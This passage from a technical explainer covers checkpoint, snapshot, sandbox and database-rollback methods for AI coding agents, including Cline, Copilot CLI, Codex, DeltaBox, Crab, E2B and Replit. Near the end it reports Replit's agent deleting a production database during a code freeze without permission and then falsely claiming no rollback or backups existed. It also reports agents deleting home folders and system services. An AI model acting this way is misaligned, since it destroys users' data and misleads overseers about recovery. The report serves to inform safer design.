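Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool with hidden code that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Approvers that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither, because the text was the same in both. On SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

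These results suggest that inspecting effects works much better than reading commands, though the second model still makes mistakes. In the invented session, Caper's report would have shown the deletion of .env.local, which had no obvious connection to the request. The method also depends on keeping every effect inside the container until the second model decides, so Wu and colleagues turned off outside network access. A shell command to charge the wrong customer would therefore have failed in that container, but so would a command to charge the right one.

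## Git snapshots of the whole project folder

A harness that saves the whole project folder doesn't have to predict which files a shell command will change. Hermes takes such snapshots only before edits and commands that look risky. Several other coding agents take them routinely and store them with Git, which can hold many versions of a folder without duplicating unchanged files.

### How a shadow repository works

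Git usually keeps its database in a folder named .git inside the project, but it can keep the database elsewhere and still read the project's files. A shadow repository depends on this option. The tool creates a second database, often in the user's home folder, and points it at the same project, so its snapshots never appear in the user's own history. Saving and restoring then takes five steps:

1. Git scans the project folder for files that are new, changed or missing since the last snapshot. It skips files that match its ignore rules.
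2. Git computes a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each new or changed file and stores the contents under that hash. If the database already holds the same contents, Git stores nothing new.
3. Git writes a tree, which lists the files in a folder by name and gives the hash of each one's contents. Each subfolder has a tree of its own.
4. The tool notes the identifier of the top tree and the point in the session it belongs to.
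5. To restore, Git reads the tree and writes the listed contents back into the folder. The tool may then delete files that the tree doesn't list.

*ghost_commits.rs*, a source file from OpenAI's Codex CLI, contains the commands for these steps. `git add --all` does the first two, `git write-tree` does the third, and `git restore` writes the files back. Codex put its snapshots in the user's own repository, but the commands work the same way in a shadow repository.

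This method captures changes made by shell commands because it compares the folder before and after, regardless of what changed the files. If `python cleanup.py` deletes ten source files, the tree saved before the command lists all ten, and Git's database still has their contents.

Snapshots usually take little storage. If an agent changes one file in a project of 2,000, Git stores one new version of that file and new trees for the folders that contain it. Time is a bigger concern than storage, because Git has to check every file for changes for each snapshot.

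### When each tool takes a snapshot

Cline's *Checkpoints* describes the most frequent schedule. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, saves the project to a shadow repository after every tool call, including shell commands. Three edits in a row produce three checkpoints, whereas Claude Code would have one for the whole request. In the invented session, Cline would take a snapshot after the edit to models.py and another after the deletion of .env.local. The developer could then restore the first snapshot to undo the deletion and keep the edit, if that snapshot contains .env.local.

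Each Cline checkpoint has a Compare button that opens a list of changes, so the user can find the harmful step before choosing where to return. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Checkpoints are on by default, but Cline suggests disabling them if they slow down work on a very large project.

Google's Gemini CLI takes a snapshot before it changes files. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, when the user approves a tool call that modifies files, the tool saves the project files, the conversation so far and the pending call. The `/restore` command restores the files and the conversation, then shows the saved call again so that the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

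Gemini CLI's two examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint, `write_file` and `replace`, both edit files. If shell commands don't trigger one, their changes can still be undone when an edit came first, as in the invented session, because the snapshot taken before that edit holds the whole project. An agent that ran only shell commands would then have no snapshot to restore.

Two other tools take snapshots by turn, meaning one user request and the agent's work on it. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental feature of Kiro's command-line version that records a checkpoint for each turn and lists individual tool calls beneath it. This feature works differently from the checkpoints in Kiro's editor. Docker's *Snapshots* describes how Docker Agent records the folder at the start and end of each turn but keeps a checkpoint only if files have changed.

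| Tool | When it takes a snapshot | On by default | What a restore does to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | After each tool call | Yes | The user chooses |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file change | No | Returns it to the checkpoint |
| Kiro CLI | Each turn, with entries for tool calls | No | Returns it to the checkpoint |
| Docker Agent | Start and end of each turn | No | Leaves it unchanged |

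### What a snapshot of the folder leaves out

These snapshots rarely cover the whole project folder. Docker Agent copies the project's ignore rules into its shadow repository, so its snapshots omit files that Git ignores. This keeps out thousands of downloaded packages and build files that the developer can regenerate, but it also keeps out .env.local, which the developer can't regenerate.

Cline's description is less clear about ignored files. It says checkpoints "capture everything, including files not tracked by Git", which could mean only new files the user hasn't yet added to Git, or ignored files as well. Gemini CLI's description refers to the complete state of the project files but doesn't mention ignored ones. A developer who relies on either tool can test this by putting a throwaway file in an ignored location, making a checkpoint, deleting the file and restoring the checkpoint.

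Size limits exclude other files. Docker Agent skips newly added files larger than 2 MiB, so a snapshot could miss a new image or data file that an agent later deletes.

Git also does not store a folder named .git, so a shadow repository contains the project's current files but not the project's commit history. If a command deletes both the source code and .git, as in the Makefile example from Wu and colleagues, a restore brings back the code as it stood at the checkpoint, but older versions are lost unless another copy of the history exists.

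A snapshot can cover less of the project than the developer expects. Docker Agent saves only the agent's working directory, even when the Git project is larger. If the online shop keeps its website and its server program in neighbouring folders, an agent started in the website folder would have no snapshot of models.py. Docker Agent also takes no snapshots in a project that doesn't use Git. Kiro CLI works in such projects, but the user has to start checkpoints with `/checkpoint init`.

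Neither tool saves files outside its working directory, and no Git snapshot saves running processes, because Git stores only files.

Kiro CLI also deletes the shadow repository when the session ends. A developer who closes the program in the evening and notices the next morning that a file is missing has no checkpoint left. Cline keeps its checkpoints after the editor closes.

### Restoring too much

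Comparing two snapshots shows that a file changed but not who changed it, so restoring the whole folder can undo the developer's work along with the agent's.

Kiro CLI reduces this risk by offering two kinds of restore. The default reverts changed files and brings back deleted ones but keeps any file created since the checkpoint. Adding `--hard` makes the folder match the checkpoint exactly, which deletes tracked files created later. The default protects a developer's new files, but it also leaves the agent's unwanted ones in place and doesn't protect the developer's edits to files that already existed.

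GitHub's Copilot CLI began with a restore that was closer to Kiro's `--hard`. Its rewind command existed by 26 January 2026, when NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v0.0.395* (2026) listed a clearer warning for projects without Git or without any commits, where the command could not work. Copilot CLI took a snapshot each time the user entered a prompt. As GitHub described the process in June 2026, a rewind then did the following:

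1. It returned the repository to the commit and branch recorded in the snapshot.
2. It deleted files that had not existed at the time of the snapshot.
3. It reverted files that had changed since, including their permissions and whether the user had selected them for the next commit.
4. It removed the later part of the conversation.
5. It deleted the chosen snapshot and every later one.

Copilot CLI's rewind reversed the effects of shell commands inside the project, which Claude Code's rewind generally doesn't do. But it also reversed the user's manual edits and deleted new files, whether or not Git tracked them. A developer who wrote notes in the project folder while Copilot worked would lose them in a rewind. GitHub warned that a rewind "cannot be undone". Rewinding also deleted the later snapshots, so Copilot CLI would have no copy to restore.

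GitHub then replaced the design. NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.63-0* lists an experimental rewind that no longer needs Git, restores only the files Copilot changed and lets the user rewind the conversation without reverting the files. Both versions were in use for a time, and GitHub explained in July 2026 how to tell the "Git-based" and "tools-based" versions apart by their menus. GitHub (2026) announced the new version on 7 August in its weekly summary of Copilot releases.

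The new rewind compares each file's current contents with what Copilot last wrote there. If they match, it restores the version from before the selected prompt. If they differ, it treats the file as edited since then and skips it. It then reports how many files it restored and notes those it skipped. GitHub says the user sees a preview of the changes to each file before confirming.

Both designs have the same size limits. Copilot CLI doesn't save files over 10 MB, and if more than 500 files change in a single turn, it saves none of that turn's changes. If an agent renamed a function across 600 files, the user couldn't rewind the files for that turn, although other turns would be unaffected.

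A September 2026 copy of GitHub's documentation describes the new behaviour but still warns that rewinding restores the entire workspace, including manual edits and changes from shell commands. This old warning is almost certainly a leftover, because the steps on the same page contradict it and another GitHub page had dropped it by August. Readers who believe it will be too careful about manual edits, which does little harm, but they may also expect a rewind to bring back a file that a shell command deleted. That file would probably stay deleted, because the new design works from a record of what Copilot wrote, and the name "tools-based" suggests that this means changes made with its editing tools.

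The new rule may also skip files that the user wants back. Many projects run a formatter automatically after each edit, which Copilot CLI supports through hooks, commands that run after a tool call. If Copilot edits models.py and a formatter then changes the spacing, the file no longer matches what Copilot last wrote, so a rewind should skip it and leave both changes in place. This is an inference from GitHub's stated rule, and it would be wrong if Copilot CLI records the file's contents only after the formatter has finished. If it is right, rewind could restore very little in a project that formats every file on every edit, though the message about skipped files would alert the developer.

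The two designs fail in opposite situations because the first treated every later change as unwanted, while the second treats unexplained changes as the user's. Letting the user preview the changes and choose file by file would handle more cases than either rule, though someone who has to check 300 files may approve them all without looking.

### The undo that Codex removed

OpenAI tried storing snapshots in the user's own Git repository. Codex's *feat: git tooling for undo*, the change that introduced the code, calls them ghost commits. A Git commit normally belongs to a branch and so appears in the project's history. Codex created a commit without attaching it to any branch or tag and kept its identifier, so the snapshot could be restored but didn't appear in the history.

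To take a snapshot, Codex used a temporary index. The index is Git's list of the file versions that will go into the next commit, and adding a file to it is called staging. With a temporary index, Codex could take a snapshot without disturbing what the user had already staged. Codex (2025) dates the first version of the code to 23 September 2025 and the undo command in the terminal to 27 October.

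Because the ghost commits were stored in the user's repository, a command that deleted the project's .git folder deleted them too. Git's routine clean-up would also eventually remove them, since no branch or tag led to them.

Deciding what a restore should delete was also a problem in Codex. The first version left new files alone, and an automated test checked that a temporary file created after the snapshot survived. In a later version, Codex listed the names of all untracked and ignored files when it took the snapshot, and a restore deleted any untracked or ignored file that wasn't on the list. The same test now checks that the temporary file is gone.

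Codex normally kept only the names of ignored files, not their contents. If an agent deleted .env.local, the undo command could not restore it unless the software had told Git to include it. The command would also delete any ignored file the developer had created after the snapshot, and no snapshot would hold a copy.

Another fault was that an undo could discard a developer's selection of changes staged for the next commit, because the command that restored the files also reset the index. *Fix: /undo destructively interacts with git staging* (GalaxyDetective, 2025) corrected this on 19 December by removing the `--staged` option from the restore command.

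OpenAI later withdrew the feature. Codex's *chore: un-ship undo* turned snapshots off by default and disabled the `/undo` command. The change is undated but, judging by its number, probably came soon after the December fix. Codex's *chore: drop undo from the docs* then deleted the documentation entry for undo, an experimental feature that had been on by default.

Neither change includes a reason. In ikereinez's forum thread *Creating snapshots of previous states*, another user recalled that few people had used undo and that OpenAI's staff had struggled to maintain it. This is one person's memory, but the faults in the code make the maintenance trouble believable. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a user who wanted the command back reported that Eric Traut had given a different explanation on GitHub, which was that people commit their work with Git or rely on Codex to undo its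 own changes. Git is a real substitute for people who commit often, but having Codex undo its own changes is usually only a compensating action.

The May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists neither `/undo` nor `/rewind`. It does list `/diff`, which shows changes to the project, including files Git isn't tracking yet, and `/fork`, which copies the conversation into a new thread. Neither restores a file. In August, users in the second forum thread were still asking for undo, and one offered a home-made add-on that reverts code with Git. Codex users who want to be able to restore their files reliably therefore have to make a commit or other copy before the agent starts.

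### Checkpoints as a reason to stop asking for approval

Many harnesses ask the user to approve an edit or command before running it. Cline has an auto-approve setting that skips this step, and it presents checkpoints as the reason this is safe enough, saying that with them "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". Cline recommends turning on auto-approve for both file edits and commands, letting the agent finish, reviewing the result and restoring an earlier checkpoint if something is wrong.

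Checkpoints work well for many kinds of mistakes. If an agent rewrites twelve source files badly and the developer notices when the tests fail, restoring the checkpoint takes seconds. Approving the twelve edits one at a time would probably have taken longer, and people who approve dozens of requests in a row stop reading them carefully.

The claim fails for commands, because auto-approve permits actions that checkpoints can't undo. A command can drop a database column, charge a card or delete files in another folder, and Cline's snapshot contains none of these. Manual approval was the only safeguard against such effects, and auto-approve removes it. The review at the end can't replace it, because by then the agent has already charged the card.

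Codex users have reported losses of this kind. OpenAI's explanation of the deleted home folders, which Willison quoted, listed full access to the machine, no sandbox and no automatic review of the agent's actions among the most common circumstances. A snapshot of the project folder would have saved at most part of what those users lost. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user named lasertiger blamed Codex for more than $10,000 in losses. Systemd starts and manages services on most Linux machines, and its files and processes lie outside any ordinary project folder. The account is unconfirmed and concerns Codex, not Cline, but neither tool's snapshots could undo the kind of damage it describes.

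Automatic approval suits edits inside the project, because a checkpoint can reverse them. It also suits commands that run in a sandbox without access to the network, valuable credentials or files elsewhere on the machine. A developer who turns it on for every command is relying on the agent not to make a serious mistake outside the project folder.

### Which of the six actions come back

In the invented session, a whole-folder snapshot from before the request can reverse action 1 and may reverse action 2. The difference between tools lies mostly in how they treat ignored files and shell commands:

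| Tool | Restores models.py (action 1) | Restores .env.local (action 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, Gemini CLI | Yes | Only if their snapshots include ignored files |
| Docker Agent | Yes | No, because Git ignores the file |
| Copilot CLI since August 2026 (GitHub) | Yes, unless something has changed the file since Copilot's edit | Probably not, because a shell command deleted it |

None of them reverses actions 3 to 6, whose effects lie outside the project's files.

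## Copy-on-write sandboxes and snapshots of running machines

Git snapshots leave out running processes, everything outside the project folder and often the files that Git ignores. If the agent works inside a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, the software that runs the sandbox can save all of these because it controls the sandbox's disk and memory. Copying a whole machine after every step would take too long, so most sandbox snapshot systems use copy-on-write, which makes a quick copy by sharing the original data and storing only the parts that later change.

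### Copying only what changes

A disk holds data in blocks, often 4 KB each, and the filesystem keeps a map of which blocks belong to which file. To take a copy-on-write snapshot, the filesystem saves the map without copying the blocks. When a program later changes a block, the filesystem writes the new version somewhere else and updates the live map, while the saved map still points to the old version. To restore the snapshot, the filesystem makes the saved map live again.

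Suppose a project takes up 2 GB and the agent changes 40 MB of it. A full copy writes all 2 GB before the agent can start. Yan's prototype added about 1.8 seconds for a 250 MB project, and at that rate the copy would take nearly 15 seconds. A copy-on-write snapshot writes almost nothing at first, then about 40 MB of changed blocks as the agent works. Ten such checkpoints would need about 400 MB, compared with 20 GB for full copies.

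The space saved depends on where the changes fall. Ten thousand one-character edits, each in a different block, also use 40 MB. Some systems share whole files instead of blocks, so changing one line of a 500 MB file makes them copy all 500 MB.

A deleted file survives in the snapshot because the saved map still points to its blocks. It doesn't matter which command deleted the file or whether Git ignores it, so a disk snapshot taken before the request would contain .env.local. The filesystem also records changes as programs make them, whereas Git has to search the folder for changes each time.

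The same method works for memory, which the operating system divides into pages, usually 4 KB each. On Linux, a process can call `fork` to create a second process that shares its pages. When either process writes to a shared page, the operating system first gives that process its own copy. If the second process stays frozen, it preserves the first one's memory as it was when it forked.

### Why disk and memory have to match

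A program that keeps running through a restore may overwrite the restored files with data it held in memory from before the restore. The problem is severe for a database server, which holds recently used records in memory and writes them to disk later, so replacing its files while it runs can leave a mixture of old and new records.

Open files cause a related problem. On Linux, a program that has opened a file is connected to the file itself, not to its name. If a restore puts a different file under that name, the program can keep writing to the discarded one. Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem, because the program resumes with outdated information about the files.

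The saved disk and process states must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* warns that simply combining separate disk and process snapshot tools can pair states that never existed together, or resume a program before its files are restored. The safe approach is to save both states while the program is idle between actions and, when restoring, to resume the program only after both are in place.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how often missing process memory matters. They took recorded tasks that agents had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each and tried several ways of recovering. On SWE-bench, where the agent fixes bugs and the score depends on the final code, restoring the conversation and the files succeeded every time. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks often depend on programs that keep running, the same method succeeded in 28% of tasks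 with Claude Code and 42% with another agent, iFlow-cli. Restoring the conversation alone succeeded in 8% to 13% of tasks across the two benchmarks.

A disk snapshot is therefore enough for much ordinary code repair, but not for work that starts servers. The experiment covers only processes ended by a crash. After an undo that restores only the disk, processes keep running with memory that no longer matches the disk, which could do more harm.

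### DeltaBox

*DeltaBox* is a research sandbox that saves and restores files and processes in milliseconds. Its file component, DeltaFS, extends overlayfs, a Linux filesystem that stacks layers and shows them to programs as one folder. Only the top layer accepts changes, and a program sees each file as it appears in the highest layer that contains it. To make a checkpoint, DeltaFS freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore a checkpoint, it brings back that checkpoint's list of layers and adds an empty layer on top, which takes 0.19 milliseconds however old the checkpoint is.

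Ordinary overlayfs can't switch layers while programs have files open, because it fixes the layers when the filesystem is mounted. DeltaFS gives each arrangement of layers a number. When a program uses a file it opened earlier, DeltaFS checks whether the number has changed and, if so, finds the right version in the new layers. It also copies only the 4 KB blocks that change, whereas ordinary overlayfs can copy the entire file.

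The process component, DeltaCR, makes two copies of the agent's process at each checkpoint:

1. The process forks, and DeltaCR freezes the new process as a template.
2. In the background, CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running processes to disk, writes a second copy that remains available if DeltaCR later drops the template to free memory.
3. To restore, DeltaCR ends the current process and forks the template. If the template is gone, it rebuilds the process from the CRIU copy.

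A fork copies only one thread of a process and none of the other programs the process has started. If other threads or programs are running at a checkpoint, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU, which is slower. In the invented session, DeltaBox would probably use CRIU for a checkpoint made after the agent had started the development server. Connections to the language model stay in a separate process because copying a live connection would break it.

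*DeltaBox* compares the system with Git worktrees, Btrfs, LVM, Firecracker and E2B. A Git worktree is an additional working folder attached to the same repository. Btrfs, a filesystem, and LVM, Linux's tool for managing disk volumes, both offer copy-on-write snapshots. Firecracker runs small virtual machines, and its snapshots save a machine's memory but need another tool for the disk. E2B is a company that runs sandboxes for agents.

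| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Saves files | Saves processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms | No | Yes |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

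The first three rows give general ranges, while the last two are averages from one test. In the same test, Firecracker combined with a separate disk snapshot took 0.65 seconds to save and 2.57 seconds to restore. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of work doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model. A restore from the CRIU copy takes 9.29 milliseconds.

The test used bugs from SWE-bench Verified in four groups of Python projects: Django, SymPy, scientific packages such as Astropy, and smaller tools such as pytest. The agent used tree search, which means it tried a change, checked the result and returned to an earlier state to try another. Each run had 30 rounds, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. In a replay of 12 of these runs, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B, while DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time taken by the model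 and its actions.

Speed matters more for searches like these, and for training, than for undoing one mistake, when a developer will hardly notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second. For training, DeltaBox can start 64 copies of one sandbox at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Low-overhead checkpoints also help with ordinary mistakes, because a system that can take one after every action will have one from just before the mistake.

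DeltaBox gives up some coverage for this speed. It runs several attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share any files outside the project folder. DeltaBox doesn't checkpoint those shared files, so if an agent installs a package outside the folder, the package is still there after a restore.

### Saving only after steps that changed something

Crab, built by Wu and colleagues, reduces the number of checkpoints instead of making each one faster. Companies run many sandboxes on one computer, and saving their memory all at once overloads its disks. In one test, 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. Yet more than 75% of the agents' turns (one model response and the tool calls it leads to) changed nothing that a later recovery would need.

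Since a command's text doesn't reveal its effects, Crab observes them from the operating system:

1. A proxy between the agent and the model waits for the agent's next request to the model, which means that the turn's tool calls have finished.
2. Crab checks what has changed since the last checkpoint. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, to follow changes to files. Other Linux records show which processes have started or ended and which memory pages the surviving ones have written to.
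3. Crab then saves nothing, only the files, only the processes, or both.
4. The save runs while the model prepares its response. If the response arrives first, Crab holds it back until the save is complete.

Only lasting changes trigger a save, so a process that starts and ends within the turn doesn't trigger one. If only the files have changed, Crab pairs the new file snapshot with the latest process snapshot. It offers the pair for recovery only when both parts are complete.

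Crab saved nothing after 87% of turns with Claude Code and 70% with iFlow-cli. On 2,063 hand-labelled turns, it missed no change to files or processes, and its false alarms led to only a few unneeded file snapshots. Every task recovered from its crash and finished within 1.9% of the time it would have taken without one. Saving everything after every turn also let every task recover, but tasks took up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one machine.

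DeltaBox has an optional shortcut with a similar purpose, but it checks the command's text against a list of read-only commands such as `cat` and `grep`. DeltaBox still saves the file layer if anything has changed, so misclassifying a command doesn't lose file changes. Crab's method suits agents that mostly run scripts, because a list of commands can't classify those.

Wu and colleagues also used one recorded run to estimate how much time an agent would save if it could restore its own sandbox. While trying to start a virtual machine, the agent had to clean up after itself six times, and a process it could not kill blocked a network port for minutes. The researchers calculated that replacing the clean-ups with restores would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds, assuming the agent knew when to restore and how far back to go.

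### E2B's snapshots

E2B sells access to cloud sandboxes that developers control from their own programs. A snapshot captures a running sandbox's files and memory, including its processes. Developers choose when their programs take one, and E2B suggests doing so before a risky operation such as a database migration. Taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its active connections, so client programs must reconnect.

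To roll back, the program starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. The original sandbox, including any faulty script or server inside it, keeps running and can send requests until the program shuts it down or its time limit expires. A developer who rolls back because of a runaway process therefore also has to shut down the original sandbox.

E2B also lets developers pause a sandbox and resume it later. E2B says pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory and resuming takes about one second. At that rate, pausing a machine with 8 GiB would take about half a minute. Saving a machine of about that size took much less time in the *DeltaBox* test, probably because the test used incremental snapshots, which store only the memory that has changed.

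Developers who don't need to preserve running programs can save only the disk. As E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* explains, a sandbox started from such a snapshot reboots, which takes several seconds, and any server inside has to start again. Rebooting avoids the mismatch between old memory and restored files, because no process survives with outdated file contents in memory.

### Restoring the agent's context too

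A restored machine also may not match the agent's conversation history. Many agents run outside the sandbox and send commands into it, so a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include their history. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If a restore then brings back the infected files but leaves the agent's history unchanged, the agent may release them as verified.

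*AgentRewind* saves the conversation and the workspace files together each time the model is about to make a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a short note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent doesn't repeat the failed attempt.

The system's developers tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. They then removed one part at a time:

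| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, but no note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding. The agent resumes with no record of the changes it made after the restored point, but they are still on disk.

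In one task, an agent using the weaker GPT-5.4 mini had to preserve six deliberately malformed files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. Without rewinding, it recreated malformed files that behaved correctly but had different contents, and failed the task. With AgentRewind, it recovered the originals, kept the repairs it had made earlier and succeeded.

The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. On MettleBench, the agent learns which requirement it missed after each failed submission, and few real projects have such thorough checks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

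### What a restore cannot call back

Every system described so far restores only state that it controls. If an agent in a sandbox has charged a card, restoring the sandbox does not reverse the charge. The restored agent may also have no record of the charge and may charge the card again.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. A restore deletes the report but leaves the corrections, so the developer loses the most convenient account of what the agent did.

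If a shell command charges a customer, prints the result and exits, it changes no file and leaves no process running, so Crab would classify the turn as needing no checkpoint. This is correct for recovering the sandbox, but the turn with the most serious consequences can look the same to Crab as one that only read a file.

### Cutting off the network

A sandbox without a network connection can't cause these effects. E2B's *Internet access* states that sandboxes can reach the internet by default, though developers can block all outgoing connections or allow only certain domains.

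OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex cloud, which runs Codex in containers on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script first installs the project's packages with full internet access. The agent then starts work with internet access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* attributes this default to risks such as hidden instructions in web pages and leaks of code or passwords. OpenAI also removes stored secrets before the agent starts, so the agent couldn't read a payment key kept as a secret even with the network on. Ordinary environment variables remain available.

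The protection starts only after setup. If a setup script changes a remote database, neither the later cut-off nor restoring the container reverses the change. The cut-off may also not cover tools that run outside the sandbox, such as those from some MCP servers.

The drawback is that the agent can't do work that needs the network, such as installing a package that the setup script left out, looking up current documentation or testing the site against a hosted database. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, users reported failed installations, and one explained that every dependency has to go into the setup script. When OpenAI added optional internet access, Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* listed running scripts that contact staging servers (test copies of a live service) among the tasks this made possible.

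Codex users can also allow access to only certain domains. OpenAI's preset list for downloading packages includes github.com, where an agent with the right credentials could also publish code or open an issue. Another setting limits requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for reading. This blocks most direct changes, but some services wrongly make changes in response to GET requests, and a GET request's URL can carry private data out.

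### Results that leave the sandbox

An agent's work is only useful if some of it leaves the sandbox. Codex cloud copies the project's code into a container and, when the agent finishes, shows the user a diff, or list of code changes. The user can then open a pull request to propose adding those changes to the shared project.

A copy protects the original while the agent works. In the invented session, the container would have started without the developer's .env.local, which isn't in the repository, so the agent could not have deleted the original. To make the site work, the setup script would have had to create a substitute, and the developer would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted it.

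Once the user accepts the changes, restoring or deleting the sandbox doesn't remove them from the shared project, colleagues' computers or a website that has already been updated. The developer has to reverse them with a new commit, which is a compensating action.

The copied code can also do things the sandbox prevented. Suppose the agent, working without a network, writes a script that drops the column from the customer table. Inside the sandbox the script is only a file, and a restore removes it. If the developer accepts it and the shop runs such scripts automatically when it updates, the script drops the column from the live database. The last chance to prevent this is the diff review, where the reviewer has to predict the script's effects from its text.

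### The six actions after restoring a machine

Suppose the whole invented session ran in an E2B sandbox with internet access, and the developer's program took a full snapshot just before the request. The result then depends on where the development database runs:

| Action | Database inside the sandbox | Database outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit to models.py | Reversed | Reversed |
| 2. Deletion of .env.local | Reversed | Reversed |
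| 3. Development server | Not running in the new sandbox | Not running in the new sandbox |
| 4. Dropped column | Reversed, including its data | Remains dropped |
| 5. Charge of $20 | Remains | Remains |
| 6. Emailed receipt | Remains | Remains |

If the snapshot includes the database, restoring it makes models.py and the customer table match again, but also removes anything else written to the database since the snapshot. Otherwise, models.py again defines a field whose column is missing, the same fault a file checkpoint produces.

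A disk-only snapshot gives the same results after a reboot, except that the database server also has to start again. AgentRewind would reverse only actions 1 and 2. DeltaBox would reverse those and should end the development server if it tracks that server as part of the agent's process. It would recover the column only if the database kept its files in the project folder.

If the agent's payment, email and database tools ran inside the sandbox, blocking the sandbox's network would have stopped actions 5 and 6, and also action 4 if the database was outside. The developer would then have had to bill the customer separately and could have noticed the wrong name on the invoice.

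## Rolling back databases

None of the checkpoints described so far can restore a database that runs on another machine. Databases have their own ways of returning to an earlier state, and some companies that host coding agents have linked these to their checkpoints.

### Why old code fails on a changed database

A program reads and changes its data by sending requests, called queries, to the database server. When a harness restores models.py, it changes the program that sends the queries but leaves the database unchanged, because it sends no queries to the server itself.

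The code may then no longer match the database's schema (its structure of tables and columns). In the invented session, the restored code would get an error whenever it queried the dropped column. If the agent had instead added a required column with no default value, the older code would not fill it in, and the server would reject every new customer record. Replit's *Production Databases* lists both kinds of change among those that can break an app's existing code.

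Developers usually change a schema with migrations, which are scripts that run in a fixed order. Restoring the project files can delete a migration script but leave its effect in the database. A later script may then fail because it tries to add a column that already exists. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) lists broken queries, failed migrations and mismatched data as the likely results of reverting code alone.

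An agent can quickly add back a dropped column, but the new column is empty. Recovering the old values requires a copy of the data made before the drop.

### Going back to a chosen moment

The simplest older copy of a database is a backup, such as a full copy made every night. If an agent drops a column at five in the afternoon, restoring the previous night's backup recovers the column but loses everything written since.

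Postgres, a widely used database server, keeps a more detailed record called the write-ahead log. According to Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, the server writes every modification to this log before changing the data itself. A server with a full copy of the database and all the log entries since can restore the database to any moment in that period by replaying the changes up to then. This is called point-in-time recovery, and it works only as far back as the server has kept the log.

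Neon uses copy-on-write storage, so it can create a branch of a database without making a full copy. A branch is a second database that starts from the first one's state at a chosen moment and shares its stored data. Later changes to either one don't affect the other.

Replit, whose website lets people build and publish apps by instructing an agent, used these branches for its checkpoints. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes the design. Each checkpoint had a Git commit for the files and a timestamp for the database. Replit didn't have to copy the data at that moment, because Neon was already keeping its history, typically for up to seven days. When a user previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier, the following happened:

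1. Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon started a temporary server for the branch, and the preview connected to it. Nothing the user did in the preview could change the app's real data.
3. Replit loaded the matching Git commit and the agent's memory from that time, then built the old version of the app in a temporary environment.

If the user then chose to roll back, Replit replaced the app's current database with the branch. The code and the schema matched because both came from the same moment.

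Landgraf and Soto show other developers how to build a similar feature. Their demonstration takes a database snapshot after every prompt and records its identifier in a second database. If the identifiers were stored in the app's own database, restoring it to an earlier checkpoint would erase the entries for all later ones.

### The July 2025 deletion at SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

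Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without approval. These were only instructions to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after seeing that the database appeared empty. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that such push commands make a database match the schema in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. But the agent said the database looked empty before it ran the command, so its account doesn't establish what went wrong first.

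The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that there were no automatic backups. There was a backup, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback as reversing database changes.

SaaStr noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information can still answer confidently, and a user who believes it may give up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. After a loss like this, the platform's recovery menu and support staff are better sources than the agent.

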